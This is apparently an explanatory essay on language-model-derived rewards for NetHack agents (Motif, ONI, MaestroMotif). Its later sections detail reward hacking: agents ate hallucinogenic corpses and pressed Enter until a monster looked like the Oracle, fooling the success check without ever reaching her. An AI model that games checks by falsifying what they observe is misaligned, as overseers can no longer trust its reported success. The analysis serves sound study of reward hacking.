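All three versions penalise repetition by dividing the reward by the cube of the message count, as Motif does. In a later revision of the paper, Zheng and colleagues tested another method, ELLM-BoW, in which a language model suggests goals and the agent earns more when a message resembles one of them. ELLM-BoW performed well with the penalty, but without it the agents had a success rate of zero on all three tasks in the comparison. This is further evidence that the penalty matters. It fits the idea that agents otherwise settle for repeating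 a favoured message, though the success rate doesn't show what they did instead.

ONI has an advantage over Motif when the agent reaches new situations, because the language model can label messages that no earlier agent had produced. But it still labels them based only on the text, so if an agent found an easy way to produce a message that gets labeled as helpful, more labels would not correct the reward. Zheng and colleagues say only one thing about exploitation, which is that earlier work found that agents can solve the Oracle task through reward hacking. They kept the task in their tests because they still consider it a hard problem with a sparse reward, and they do not report whether ONI's agents reached the real Oracle.

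## What agents trained on the preference reward do

In the score task, agents trained only on the preference reward finished with higher in-game scores than agents trained on the score itself, a result that surprised Klissarov and colleagues. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards scored highest.

All three kinds of agent had the same network and training procedure, and the results are averages over ten training runs. The researchers also tried giving score-trained agents novelty bonuses, including random network distillation, which Küttler and colleagues had used in 2020. None significantly raised the score.

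### Why another reward can produce a higher score

The score-trained agents were outscored, so they must have stopped short of the maximum score. Training improves a policy in small steps, so an agent can get stuck in a way of playing that no small change improves. The score-trained agents got stuck on diving, because taking the next staircase earns 50 points almost at once, while an agent that stays to fight may die many times before it learns to fight well enough to earn more.

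The preference reward gives the agent smaller successes to learn from, and Klissarov and colleagues think its anticipatory rewards, such as the one for opening a door, may explain the result. Scores fell as they gave the score more weight in the sum, which fits this explanation.

The result therefore shows that agents learn more easily from the preference reward, but not that this reward describes winning play better. All the agents were still near the top of the dungeon, where almost any competent fighting and exploring raises the score.

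The staircase tasks test the same idea with a sparser reward. The agent gets 50 for entering dungeon level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the task, and nothing before that. In the level 2 task, agents with the preference reward learned faster than the others, but agents with random network distillation ended up with a higher success rate. In the level 3 and level 4 tasks, agents with only the task's reward never succeeded, nor did agents with random network distillation. Agents with only the preference reward reached these levels in a good share of games, and adding the task's reward helped further.

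An appendix to *Motif* reports that some of the other exploration methods also helped in the level 4 task, as long as the agent received the task's reward as well. A language model is therefore not the only way to get an agent down three staircases, though none of these other methods helped in the score task.

### How the three kinds of agent played

Klissarov and colleagues also compared how the agents in the score task behaved. The agents trained on the score descended quickly, much like the monks of 2020, for the points and the gold on each new level, and they met monsters too strong for them.

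Agents trained only on the preference reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and survived longer. Agents trained on both rewards died sooner because they descended further, but they fought better at those depths and collected more gold and points. Careful human players also gain strength before descending, and the AutoAscend bot is programmed to do the same.

A camper could also live long and kill many monsters. Agents trained only on the preference reward did reach dungeon levels 3 and 4 in the staircase tasks, which rules out the extreme case of never descending. The penalty for repeated messages also makes it unrewarding to kill the same few kinds of monster for a whole game. But we can't tell from kills, experience and survival time whether these heroes were preparing to go deeper or had found a safer way to collect reward. It would help to know how deep each hero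 got after reaching a given experience level.

### How independent was the preference reward?

The preference reward was connected to the score in two ways, which makes the higher scores it produced less remarkable. The default prompt told the language model to prefer agents that maximise the score, and the messages that the model judged came from agents trained on the score.

Agents trained only on the preference reward still played well when the prompt left out the hint about the score (the zero-knowledge prompt), but adding the hint raised their scores significantly. Part of the advantage in the main result therefore came from telling the model what earns points.

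Even without the hint, Llama 2's description of good play overlaps with what the score rewards. When Klissarov and colleagues asked it about NetHack, it correctly named the Amulet as the goal and mentioned monsters, treasure, food and managing resources. In the published comparisons of messages, which used the default prompt, it described the goal as descending, "collecting treasure and killing monsters" and reaching the Amulet. Online text about NetHack contains plenty of advice about fighting and treasure, so a model trained on it will tend to favour many of the events that the score rewards.

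The zero-knowledge prompt doesn't test the influence of the recordings, because Klissarov and colleagues used the same pairs of messages with every prompt. Their experiments with lower-scoring recordings show that the recorded agents didn't need to be good at the game. But the recorded agents had still trained on the score, and the new agents trained on the sum of both rewards, so these experiments provide little evidence about the preference reward alone.

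ONI, the later system that collects judgements during play, doesn't use the recordings but keeps the hint about the score in its default prompt. Together, the two systems show that agents can do without either the hint or the recordings of score-trained agents, but not whether they can do without both at once and still outscore agents trained on the score.

### Steering with the prompt

If the language model's judgements determine how the agents play, giving the model different instructions should produce agents that play differently. Klissarov and colleagues tested this with the three prompts that favour gold, descending or fighting, and compared each resulting agent with one trained using the zero-knowledge prompt. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

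| Instruction | Measure | Increase | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | Gold collected | 106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | Dungeon level reached | 17% | 9% to 26% |
| Engage in combat | Monsters killed | 150% | 140% to 161% |

All three intervals are above zero, so the instructions worked. Changing only a sentence or two in the prompt doubled the gold or more than doubled the kills.

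The effect on depth was much smaller. If agents with the zero-knowledge prompt reached level 3 on average, a 17% increase would be about half a level. The effect was probably smaller partly because descending is more dangerous than picking up gold, and no instruction makes the hero stronger. The descending prompt also included an instruction never to prefer fighting, though a hero has to fight to survive on deeper levels.

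The penalty for repetition is probably another reason. It sharply reduces the reward for each further staircase, but messages about gold and kills vary in wording, so their reward falls less.

### The size of the language model

A language model needs some knowledge of NetHack to judge the game's messages. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model that Klissarov and colleagues considered, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. Llama 2 had the necessary knowledge. The researchers trained agents for the level 3 staircase task with judgements from its 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions, and the success rate rose with each increase in size.

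Zheng and colleagues did not find this pattern when they reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 models. Agents trained with the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well on the score and Oracle tasks as those trained with the 70-billion-parameter version. The two experiments used different models and partly different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Plausibly, the small 2024 model had enough knowledge to judge messages from the first few levels, unlike the small 2023 model. A larger model might still help with messages from deeper levels, which these agents rarely saw.

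### ONI's results

Zheng and colleagues compared ONI with Motif, using five training runs per method. ONI's classification version, in which a small network learns to predict whether the language model would label a message helpful, matched Motif on the score task and on the staircase tasks for levels 3 and 4. Agents trained only on each task's own reward did reasonably well on the score task but failed completely on the staircase tasks.

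The researchers also trained agents with no task reward and measured their experience level, dungeon level, gold and how many different places they visited. ONI's classification version beat Motif on three of these four measures without the billion steps of play by score-trained agents that Motif needs for its recordings. This is the best evidence that those recordings are not essential.

Running ONI's language model on four graphics cards instead of one greatly increased the number of labelled messages, but the agents played no better. When the researchers kept only one label in a hundred, the classification version did about as well as before. The retrieval version did much worse, because it can reward only the exact messages it has labels for.

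The comparison with ELLM-BoW, the word-matching method from the last section, raises a harder question about what the language model contributes. ELLM-BoW came close to Motif and ONI or matched them on the standard tasks, even though it uses no language model to judge the messages. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adds up the lists for all the words in a text. The closer a message's total is to the goal's total, the more reward the agent gets. For these tests the researchers wrote the goal themselves, using the same sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs that serves as the hint in ONI's prompt.

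It still matters which messages earn a reward, because Klissarov and colleagues found that a reward of 1 for every message didn't raise scores significantly. But ELLM-BoW's success suggests that a crude selection is enough for the early game. If the goal sentence mentions monsters, gold and stairs, rewarding messages with related words and discounting repetitions gives the agent most of what it needs.

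ELLM-BoW and ONI differed when Zheng and colleagues tried two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. ELLM-BoW adds up the words in a goal, which loses the information about which activity is forbidden. Its rewards for the two goals were therefore nearly the same, and the two agents collected similar amounts of gold and killed similar numbers of monsters. ONI's agents followed the instructions, one concentrating on gold and the other on fighting. Using a language model to interpret the goal is therefore useful for steering agents, even if a simpler method is enough to play the first few levels well.

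### MaestroMotif

A single preference reward gives an agent general habits, such as opening doors and fighting weak monsters, but a player also has to do particular things in a particular order. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such tasks by training several skills, each with its own preference reward, and having a language model write programs that combine them.

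The researchers began by describing five skills in English:

- The Discoverer explores the current level, fights and collects items.
- The Descender finds a staircase and goes down.
- The Ascender finds a staircase and goes up.
- The Merchant deals with shopkeepers.
- The Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed.

For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B used the skill's description to compare pairs of moments from recorded games played by Motif's agents and by humans, and the researchers fitted a reward to its choices as in Motif. Messages alone gave the model too little information, so the researchers also gave it the hero's statistics, such as dungeon level and experience level, and how the situation had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without the statistics, performance dropped to roughly 30% of its full level.

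MaestroMotif also penalizes repetition over a shorter period, counting how often an event has occurred in the last 20 steps, whereas Motif counts over the whole game. The shorter count suits a skill like descending, since a hero who takes one staircase every few hundred steps can get the full reward each time. But it would also let an agent wait 20 steps and collect the full reward for an easy event again, which Motif's longer count prevents.

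A larger version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, then wrote short Python programs that determine when each skill may start, when it should stop and which skill comes next. During training, one of these programs switched between skills within each game. Switching was important because a hero has to explore and descend before finding a shop or an altar. When the researchers trained each skill in separate games, the agent failed to learn most of the skills.

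Once the skills are trained, a user describes a new task in English, and the language model writes a program that chooses among them. The model tests the program in a simple simulation it also wrote, and revises the program up to three times. The skills get no further training.

Klissarov and colleagues tested the system on places and activities from the early game. This table compares it with three alternatives. The first three rows show how often agents reached a place, and the last three show average counts.

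| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Task reward plus score | Llama choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions in shops | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Items identified by price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
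| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The agents in the "task reward plus score" column are the most informative comparison for the score. They trained separately for each task, with a reward for completing it and the score added to guide them towards it. The score did not guide them there, and they could not regularly find even the entrance to the Gnomish Mines, which is on level 2, 3 or 4.

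The researchers also tested agents that aimed only for the score and agents that imitated an expert. Both scored many points but rarely did anything in the table, even though the imitators had more commands than MaestroMotif. The networks that Piterbarg and colleagues trained to imitate AutoAscend had similar limits.

MaestroMotif had an advantage in this comparison because the same people chose the skills and the tasks. The Merchant's reward comes from judgements about dealing with shopkeepers, and two of the tasks are scored on what happens in shops. An agent trained only on the score has little reason to offer an item for sale just to learn its price. The researchers wanted to show that a high score doesn't imply these abilities, and the comparison does show that, but it can't show which agent was closer to winning.

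MaestroMotif's advantage seems to come from dividing the task into skills. Extra information alone doesn't explain it, because the results of Motif and the language model that played directly barely changed when Klissarov and colleagues gave them everything in MaestroMotif's prompts. The language model's poor results are from 2024, but Cupiał and colleagues still found in 2026 that GPT-5 got much further with ready-made skills than with single keystrokes.

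MaestroMotif's limits are clearer in tasks with several parts. It succeeded in 7.1% of games when the hero had to stay on dungeon level 1 until it reached experience level 4, then find a shop, sell an item and survive for another 300 steps. It succeeded in 7.9% when the hero had to visit the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, then return to the main dungeon and reach Delphi. Its best result was 24.8%, on a task where the hero had to move between the first three levels until it had 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then try to quit the game. The alternatives that the researchers tested never succeeded at any of these tasks.

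The first of these tasks begins with camping, which makes sense there because the instruction specifies when to stop. The program can track the hero's experience level and switch to another skill, whereas an agent trained on the score has to learn on its own that leaving is worthwhile.

### What "aligned with human play" means

*Motif* calls the behaviour of agents trained on the preference reward "more aligned to a player's behavior" than that of score-trained agents. Klissarov and colleagues explain in their blog post that they mean aligned with human intuitions about NetHack, such as the idea that a hero should try to survive before rushing down to face stronger monsters. They support the claim with the comparison of the three kinds of agent, the ranking of messages and a measurement of how often agents killed their pets.

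Every hero starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, that can help in fights. Most human players would not kill their pet unless they had to. Agents trained on the preference reward killed it 33.4% of the time (± 25.1 percentage points), compared with 99.4% (± 0.6) for agents trained on the score. Killing the pet earns the agent points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points.

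The large gap between the two figures clearly shows that the score gives agents a reason to do something most players would avoid. It is weaker evidence that the preference reward gives them a reason to protect the pet, because messages below the median earn 0, so an agent that harms the pet loses no reward and only has less to gain. Agents trained on the preference reward still killed the pet in about a third of cases. The uncertainty is wide, so training runs with the same reward probably differed a great deal.

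With the default prompt, messages about kicking a pet rank near the bottom by reward, as a human player would expect, but so does the harmless "You swap places with your kitten." The fighting prompt raised the reward for starting to attack the dog, so the low reward for harming the pet depends on the prompt.

In these measurements, Klissarov and colleagues compared agents only with each other, not with human players, and judged for themselves which behaviour was more human. They could have made a direct comparison using the human games that Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues had collected, for example by checking how strong human players' heroes are when they first reach level 5. They would also have had to specify which players to use, because a typical player in that collection dies early too. The careful survivor the researchers describe is closer to an experienced player than an average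 one.

*MaestroMotif*, by Klissarov and colleagues, similarly claims that maximising the score doesn't align with the preferences of the NetHack community. The researchers took their tasks from landmarks in an illustrated guide for players, which is a reasonable source for what players consider progress, such as reaching Delphi. But the researchers measured success rates and item counts, and did not ask players to judge how the agents played.

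## How an agent was rewarded for an Oracle it never reached

In *Motif*, agents trained on the sum of the preference reward and the task's own reward were scored as succeeding at the Oracle task in about 30% of their games, but their heroes almost never left dungeon level 1, at least four floors above the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues discovered this by watching the agents play. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on the task without using human demonstrations, so the success rate had looked like one of the paper's best results.

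### The task and its check

The Oracle sells hints about the game at Delphi, which is between levels 5 and 9, according to NetHack Wiki's *Oracle (level)*. She never moves, and according to NetHack Wiki's *Oracle (monster)*, her only attack harms a hero who strikes her first. Reaching her is the hard part, because it takes at least four staircases down.

*Motif* sets the reward for finding the Oracle at 50. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.02%, from one lucky valkyrie who found her. That is exactly one game in 5,000, if the average covers the last 1,000 games of each of the five training runs.

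The NLE decides whether the hero has found the Oracle by looking at the map. After each action, its code tests one condition:

success = the Oracle's symbol is on a square next to the hero's

On a terminal, the Oracle appears as an `@`, like any shopkeeper. But the NLE gives each kind of monster its own number, and the check tests for the Oracle's number, so a shopkeeper does not count.

The reward depends on the map the player sees. Klissarov and colleagues write it as R(o), where o is the agent's observation. The observation depends on s, the actual state of the game, but can omit or misrepresent parts of it. For the Oracle task, R(o) is 50 if o shows the Oracle next to the hero, and 0 otherwise. The task's designers wanted to reward the hero for standing beside the Oracle in s. In ordinary play, o and s agree on this, because a monster next to the hero normally looks like what it is.

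The check can wrongly report success when the hero is hallucinating. Hallucination in NetHack, which is unrelated to language models inventing facts, makes the hero see monsters as other, random monsters. A jackal may look like a dragon on one screen and a shopkeeper on the next. Sooner or later it will look like the Oracle, and the check will then report that the hero has reached her.

This also casts a little doubt on the lucky valkyrie's success in 2020. The baseline agents could eat corpses too, so if the check worked the same way then, her success does not prove that she went to Delphi.

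### What the agent did

Klissarov and colleagues describe the behaviour in six steps.

1. The hero stays alive for thousands of steps, almost always on dungeon level 1, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster shown as `F`.
2. The hero kills the mold.
3. It immediately eats the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen.
4. The word "Hallu" appears at the bottom of the screen, and the hero begins to see monsters as random other ones.
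5. The agent looks for another monster and stays near it without attacking, even if the monster attacks.
6. The monster's appearance keeps changing. In the published example it looks like a yeti, `Y`, before it looks like the Oracle. The NLE then declares the task complete.

The first three steps take some skill. In the 2020 Oracle task, valkyries lasted 1,323 time steps on average and tourists 674, so surviving for thousands of time steps was already an improvement. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monsters, and the hero can't count on meeting a yellow mold early.

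The fifth step goes against the agent's usual behaviour of fighting whatever comes near. The policy must therefore respond to the hallucination somehow, perhaps through the status line or its memory of eating the corpse.

*Motif* gives no figures for how often each step fails. In the other 70% of games, the hero may have died before a mold appeared, or eaten the corpse and died beside the next monster.

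### Is 30% possible?

Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the *Motif* work with Klissarov, also described the finding online. A reader there who knew NetHack well doubted the last two steps. The reader counted about 385 types of monster and pointed out that a hallucinating hero is unlikely to see the one that matters.

Suppose that every type is equally likely and that the game picks a new one each time it redraws the monster. The chance that one redraw does not show the Oracle is 1 − 1/385, and the chance that k redraws in a row all fail to show her is that number to the power k. The hero therefore sees her at least once with probability

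P = 1 − (1 − 1/385)^k

Solving for k gives

k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − 1/385)

For a 30% chance, this is −0.3567 / −0.0026, or about 137 redraws. The next table adds two higher probabilities and repeats the calculation with 580 types, the number Küttler and colleagues give for NetHack's monsters.

| Chance of seeing the Oracle | Redraws, 385 types | Redraws, 580 types |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 137 | 207 |
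| 50% | 267 | 402 |
| 90% | 885 | 1,334 |

If the game redraws the monster once per turn, the hero has to stand next to it for 137 turns without fighting back. The reader thought a hero at experience level 1 was unlikely to survive this. A pet would be safer to stand next to, but pets move faster than the hero and wander off, so the hero would waste turns chasing it.

The hallucination also wears off, after about 200 turns by the reader's account. Even an invulnerable hero with a monster beside it for all 200 turns would see the Oracle only 41% of the time. To succeed in 30% of all games, the agent would have to spend 200 hallucinating turns beside a monster in about three quarters of them, which is hard to believe when the strategy depends on a yellow mold turning up. Two monsters next to the hero would give two chances per turn but also do more damage. The reader's objection was a good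 one, and the published steps do not resolve it.

The reader also suggested an alternative, that the check might accept any `@`. About 80 types of monster share that symbol, so two redraws would give a 37% chance of passing. But the reader added that the agent could then have passed more easily by standing next to a shopkeeper on level 2 or 3. D'Oro confirmed that the check accepts only the Oracle, so the odds on each redraw are low.

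### Pressing Enter

The objection led D'Oro to look more closely at the agent's behaviour, and he answered that the agent presses Enter. This makes the game redraw the hallucinated monsters without using any game time. The monster beside the hero gets no turn to attack, so the agent can press the key repeatedly until the monster looks like the Oracle.

The NLE includes this key so a player can read the next message when there are several. By default, the software presses it whenever the game is waiting to show more text, so an agent seldom needs it for that purpose.

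The agent loses only 0.001 or 0.01 points each time it presses Enter, which is the penalty for an action that does not advance the clock. MiniHack uses 0.01, which according to its documentation comes from the NLE's score task, so the released NLE may use 0.01 too. At that value, 885 presses lose the agent less than 9 points and give it a 90% chance of earning 50. At 0.001, they lose it less than 1 point.

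Discounting reduces the reward more, because the learning procedure counts every press of Enter as a step even though no time passes in the game. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward that arrives with probability 1/385 at each press keeps about 72% of its value on average. The agent still does far better by pressing Enter than by letting its hero be attacked.

The preference reward does not discourage useless keystrokes either, because even a bottom-ranked message such as "Unknown command 'M'." earns 0 rather than a negative reward.

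D'Oro's answer changes only the last two of the six steps. According to *Motif*, the agent must avoid all aggression and "hope to survive the encounter". If the agent presses Enter, the hero has to survive only until a monster is next to it, because game time then stops. The agent appears restrained mostly because it is pressing a key that does nothing to the monster. A pet would presumably work as well as an enemy, since it would have no time to wander off.

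The 30% is the success rate over all games, including those in which the hero never met a yellow mold, not the chance of seeing the Oracle during one hallucination, as the reader assumed. If half of the heroes got as far as hallucinating beside a monster, 60% of those would have to succeed, which takes about 352 redraws. That is more than the number of turns the hallucination lasts, but a human could do it in a few minutes of pressing a key, and a program much faster. The agent's success is then probably limited by how often a mold appears and whether the hero lives long enough to eat it.

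This account relies on D'Oro's description of what he saw. He did not say how many times the agent pressed the key or how many successes depended on it, and *Motif* does not mention the key. The account still explains the success rate much better than the published steps do, and others can test it because Klissarov and colleagues have released their training code and a script for watching a trained agent play.

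### Who found the trick

The agent found the trick by trial and error during reinforcement learning. Llama 2 had finished judging messages before the agent began to train, and its prompt did not mention the Oracle. Llama 2 could not suggest a plan to the agent, and the agent's network could not have read one.

The language model did influence what the agent tried. The preference reward favours messages about killing weak monsters and the question "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" The same question about a yellow mold differs by only a few letters and would probably earn a similar reward. This would encourage an agent to kill molds and start eating them before it has seen the Oracle's symbol.

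Nothing published suggests that the model favoured hallucination itself. One of its lowest-ranked messages is "Everything looks SO boring now.", which NetHack shows when a hallucination ends, so some heroes in the recordings must have hallucinated, even though those agents had trained only on the in-game score. The threshold again turns the low rank into a reward of 0, so the message doesn't penalise the agent for the end of a hallucination, even if its rank might seem to express a preference for hallucinating.

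*Motif* does not explain how the agent learned the rest, but the odds suggest one way it could have. A hero who eats a mold and then happens to stand next to a monster for ten redraws has about a 2.6% chance of seeing the Oracle. Training lasted two billion steps. If a game takes 4,000 steps, that is half a million games, enough for many such accidents even if few heroes ever eat a mold. Each accident earns the full reward, and training makes the actions that came before it more likely. Twenty redraws are nearly twice as likely to succeed as ten, so every small improvement in the trick brings more reward. By contrast, the task's reward gives a hero nothing for reaching level 2, 3 or 4 on the way to Delphi.

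In an appendix, Klissarov and colleagues report that agents trained with judgements from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 found the Oracle much more consistently than those trained with judgements from the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions. They present this as good performance emerging with the larger model. They don't explain how these agents reached their goal, but if they did it the same way as the agent in the main experiment, the larger model's better judgements led to more reward hacking.

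The method did not always produce the trick. Agents trained with the task's reward alone did not use it, and agents trained with a reworded prompt went down to look for the real Oracle.

### Wireheading or reward hacking?

D'Oro calls the agent's behaviour *wireheading*. The word comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres, and AI researchers use it for a system that interferes with the source or measurement of its reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. *Motif* uses a plainer term, hacking the reward function.

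D'Oro uses the term because the agent alters its own senses. Both the agent and the check learn about nearby monsters from the display, and the agent changed what the display showed by eating the corpse. The dungeon did not change, so a jackal beside the hero was still a jackal and the Oracle was still in Delphi. In the notation above, the agent made o show an Oracle that was not there in s. A person who holds a match under a thermostat to switch off the heating does something similar, since the thermostat registers heat while the room stays cold.

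In other respects the comparison with wireheading is loose. The agent ate a corpse and pressed a key, which any player may do. It did not alter the check, the number it returns, or its own network. People usually picture a wirehead as someone who stimulates themselves indefinitely and loses interest in everything else, but this agent collects the task's reward once and the game ends.

If the check had accepted any `@`, an agent could have earned the reward by standing next to a shopkeeper without hallucinating. Its view of the dungeon would have been accurate, and the only fault would have been the badly written condition. That would be reward hacking but not wireheading. *Reward hacking* covers both cases, because it means only that the agent collected the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It is the more exact term for what the Oracle agent achieved, while *wireheading* describes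 how the agent did it, by falsifying the reading that the check relied on.

A more precise condition about the map would be enough to exclude shopkeepers. But no condition about monster symbols alone can exclude a hallucinated Oracle, because her symbol is the same whether she is there or not. The check needs other information, such as the hero's status or the game's own record of its monsters.

Both terms can suggest more than the experiment by Klissarov and colleagues showed, namely that the agent understood how it was judged and set out to cheat. The researchers encourage this reading a little when they write that the agent uses hallucinogens "to dream of the goal state". Their experiment does not show that the agent knew the difference between a real Oracle and a hallucinated one. It had almost certainly never met a real one, since its heroes hardly ever left the first level, and its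 training rewarded every appearance of her symbol in the same way.

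## Why the summed reward was hacked when neither part was

The faulty check explains how a hallucinating hero could earn the Oracle reward, but not why only some agents exploited it. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents for the Oracle task under five conditions, and agents exploited the check in only one of them.

| Reward during training | What the agents did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Learned nothing useful | 0% |
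| Preference reward alone | Explored, fought and survived | 0% |
| Sum of the two | Stayed on level 1 and hallucinated the Oracle | About 30% |
| Sum, with a reworded prompt | Went down to look for the real Oracle | Shown only as a curve |
| Sum, with a check that excludes hallucination | Reached the Oracle without hallucinating | Lower than with the original check |

Klissarov and colleagues averaged their main results, including the 30%, over ten training runs, but they don't say how many runs the last two rows are based on. The zero for the preference reward comes from D'Oro's post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, and may be slightly too low. With the corrected check, agents trained on the preference reward alone did slightly better than the baselines, so a few of their heroes may have reached the real Oracle.

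### Two explanations

Klissarov and colleagues call the result *misalignment by composition*, which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour on its own. D'Oro adds that one might naively expect two harmless rewards to stay harmless when summed.

A simpler explanation is that the task reward was open to this trick from the start, and the preference reward only made the agent skilled enough to find it. An agent with the task reward alone rarely kept its hero alive long enough to meet a yellow mold, and it never earned the reward from which it could have learned what to do next.

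D'Oro's post concedes much of this. It describes the two aligned behaviours as "either an incompetent or a competent one", and says that the abilities gained from the preference reward give the agent "more surface area to exploit the task reward". *AI Finds A Way* goes further and calls the case a familiar kind of reward hacking by a much more competent agent. (It gives the success rate as 40%, while the *Motif* paper and D'Oro both give 30%.)

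Most of the evidence fits the simpler explanation. Klissarov and colleagues also added three kinds of novelty bonus to the task reward, and none of those agents made meaningful progress on the Oracle task, either as intended or by hallucinating. This suggests that adding a second reward produces the trick only if that reward teaches the agent something useful.

Results with the corrected check also show that the misbehaviour depended on the loophole in the task reward. Those agents still trained on the sum of a preference reward and a task reward, but hallucinating no longer earned them anything, and they went to the real Oracle instead.

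The effect of rewording the prompt is harder to explain by skill alone. Agents trained with the two prompts did about equally well in the score task, so they were probably about equally skilled. Both could have used the same loophole in the Oracle task, but only the agents trained with the default prompt did. The behavior that the preference reward encouraged must also have mattered, unless the difference was due to chance.

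*AI Finds A Way* describes a similar case in Minecraft, although the agent's skill came from imitation rather than from an added reward like Motif's. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate human players, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent learned to use a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted, which the reward function counted as success. A second version, which had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, when players consistently make basic tools properly, did not exploit the glitch. The researchers suspect that its stronger habits of ordinary crafting prevented this.

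One experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for the NetHack result. Researchers could train an agent on the preference reward until it survives well, then continue training on the task reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the hack would not require the summed reward. If it never did over many runs, the summed reward would contribute to the hack in some way beyond teaching the agent to survive.

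### How adding a reward can change the best policy

Misalignment by composition is possible even between two rewards that an agent has learned perfectly. If A is the average preference reward an agent collects in a game, and p is its chance of earning the 50 for the Oracle, then with Motif's weights of 0.1 and 10 and no discounting, the average total is

0.1 × A + 10 × 50 × p = 0.1A + 500p

The following table uses invented values of A and p for three policies.

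| Policy | A | p | 0.1A | 500p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore and fight all game | 300 | 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Hurry down to Delphi | 50 | 32% | 5 | 160 | 165 |
| Wait on level 1 and hallucinate | 200 | 30% | 20 | 150 | 170 |

Exploring yields the most preference reward, and hurrying to Delphi yields the most task reward. Hallucinating comes second on both but yields the highest sum. This would be misalignment by composition in a strict sense, because a perfect learner would avoid hallucinating if trained on either reward alone but choose it if trained on the sum.

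If a hero who hurries down reached Delphi in only 10% of games, that policy's total would fall to 55. Hallucinating would then be the best policy for the task reward alone, earning 150 against 50 for hurrying down. The trick would be worthwhile with or without the preference reward, which could only help the agent discover it.

The results are closer to this second case. Agents succeeded less often with the corrected check than the hallucinating agents had with the original check. The real route therefore probably earned less task reward than the trick, even before counting any preference reward. This inference assumes that training found a reasonably good version of each policy, and ignores how long each takes.

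The best policy also depends on the player's skill. An expert could probably reach Delphi in most games, perhaps before finding a yellow mold, and would have little use for the trick. The trick is attractive to an agent that can survive on the first level but not the fifth.

The preference reward still affects the agent's behaviour along the way. With a discount factor of 0.999, a guaranteed reward of 500 that is 3,000 steps away is worth only about 25 now, so small rewards for doors and kills strongly influence the agent early in the game. At 100 steps away, the same reward is worth about 450, far more than the reward for any message. The preference reward may therefore keep the hero alive through the long wait, while the task reward determines what the agent does once a mold appears.

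The agent waited only when the two rewards were summed. D'Oro describes it as running in circles on the first level until its chance comes, whereas agents with only the preference reward often reached dungeon levels 3 and 4 in the staircase tasks. The loophole is enough to explain this new behaviour, since leaving level 1 would endanger a hero who can earn 500 by staying there.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

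Adding a reward to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when designers can do this without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its *potential*. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives the added reward

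F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If F₁ is the added reward for the first step, F₂ for the second and so on, the discounted total over a game of T steps is

F₁ + γF₂ + … + γ^(T−1) F_T = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel, just as the score differences did. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the game ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the game starts, so it adds the same amount for every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

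For example, let the potential be 10 times the dungeon level, and ignore discounting. An agent whose hero goes from level 1 to level 5 earns 40 on the way down. When the game ends, the potential drops from 50 to 0, so the agent loses 50 and its total is −10. An agent whose hero dies on level 1 loses 10 at the end, so its total is also −10. The rewards for descending can speed up learning, but they cancel out by the end of the game.

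Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other added reward may give the highest total to a policy that does worse on the original task, unless the designer can assume more about that task. They traced some well-known faults in reward shaping to added rewards without this form.

Motif's preference reward is not potential-based either. An agent can earn a reward for the message "The door opens.", close the door without losing any reward, and open it again for an eighth of the first reward. With a potential-based reward, closing the door would cancel the gain from opening it, apart from the effect of discounting.

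A possible objection is that the second opening doesn't return the game to the same state, because Motif counts messages and the count has gone up. If the counts are part of the state, the preference reward at each step is the increase in a running total. For a message m with a rescaled reward r(m) above the threshold, the contribution to that total after N appearances is

r(m) × (1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … + 1/N³)

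The sum of these contributions resembles a potential, except that Motif's agents keep it when the game ends. Under potential-based shaping, an agent that had collected 200 points of preference reward would lose them all at the end, again ignoring discounting. The in-game score also differs from a potential-based reward because the agent keeps the points its hero had at death.

Potential-based shaping would not necessarily have prevented the Oracle trick. It preserves the best policy for the task reward, and this task reward counts a hallucinated Oracle as a success. If hallucinating was already the best a weak hero could do, it would still be the best after shaping. The theorem also doesn't cover which policies an agent discovers during training. Learning to survive and eat corpses from a potential-based reward might lead the agent to the same trick.

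### What changed in the reworded prompt

The reworded prompt keeps the default hint about the score. This table lists the main differences between the two prompts.

| Part of the prompt | Default | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Word for the two texts | "descriptions" | "messages" |
| What to write about them | An analysis of their "semantics" | A summary of their "meaning and obvious effect" |
| What to rely on | Information from the texts, "which may be empty" | "Factual information" from the texts |
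| Position of the hint | Before the analysis | After the analysis |
| Uncertainty | No request to discuss it | "Comment on uncertainty" |
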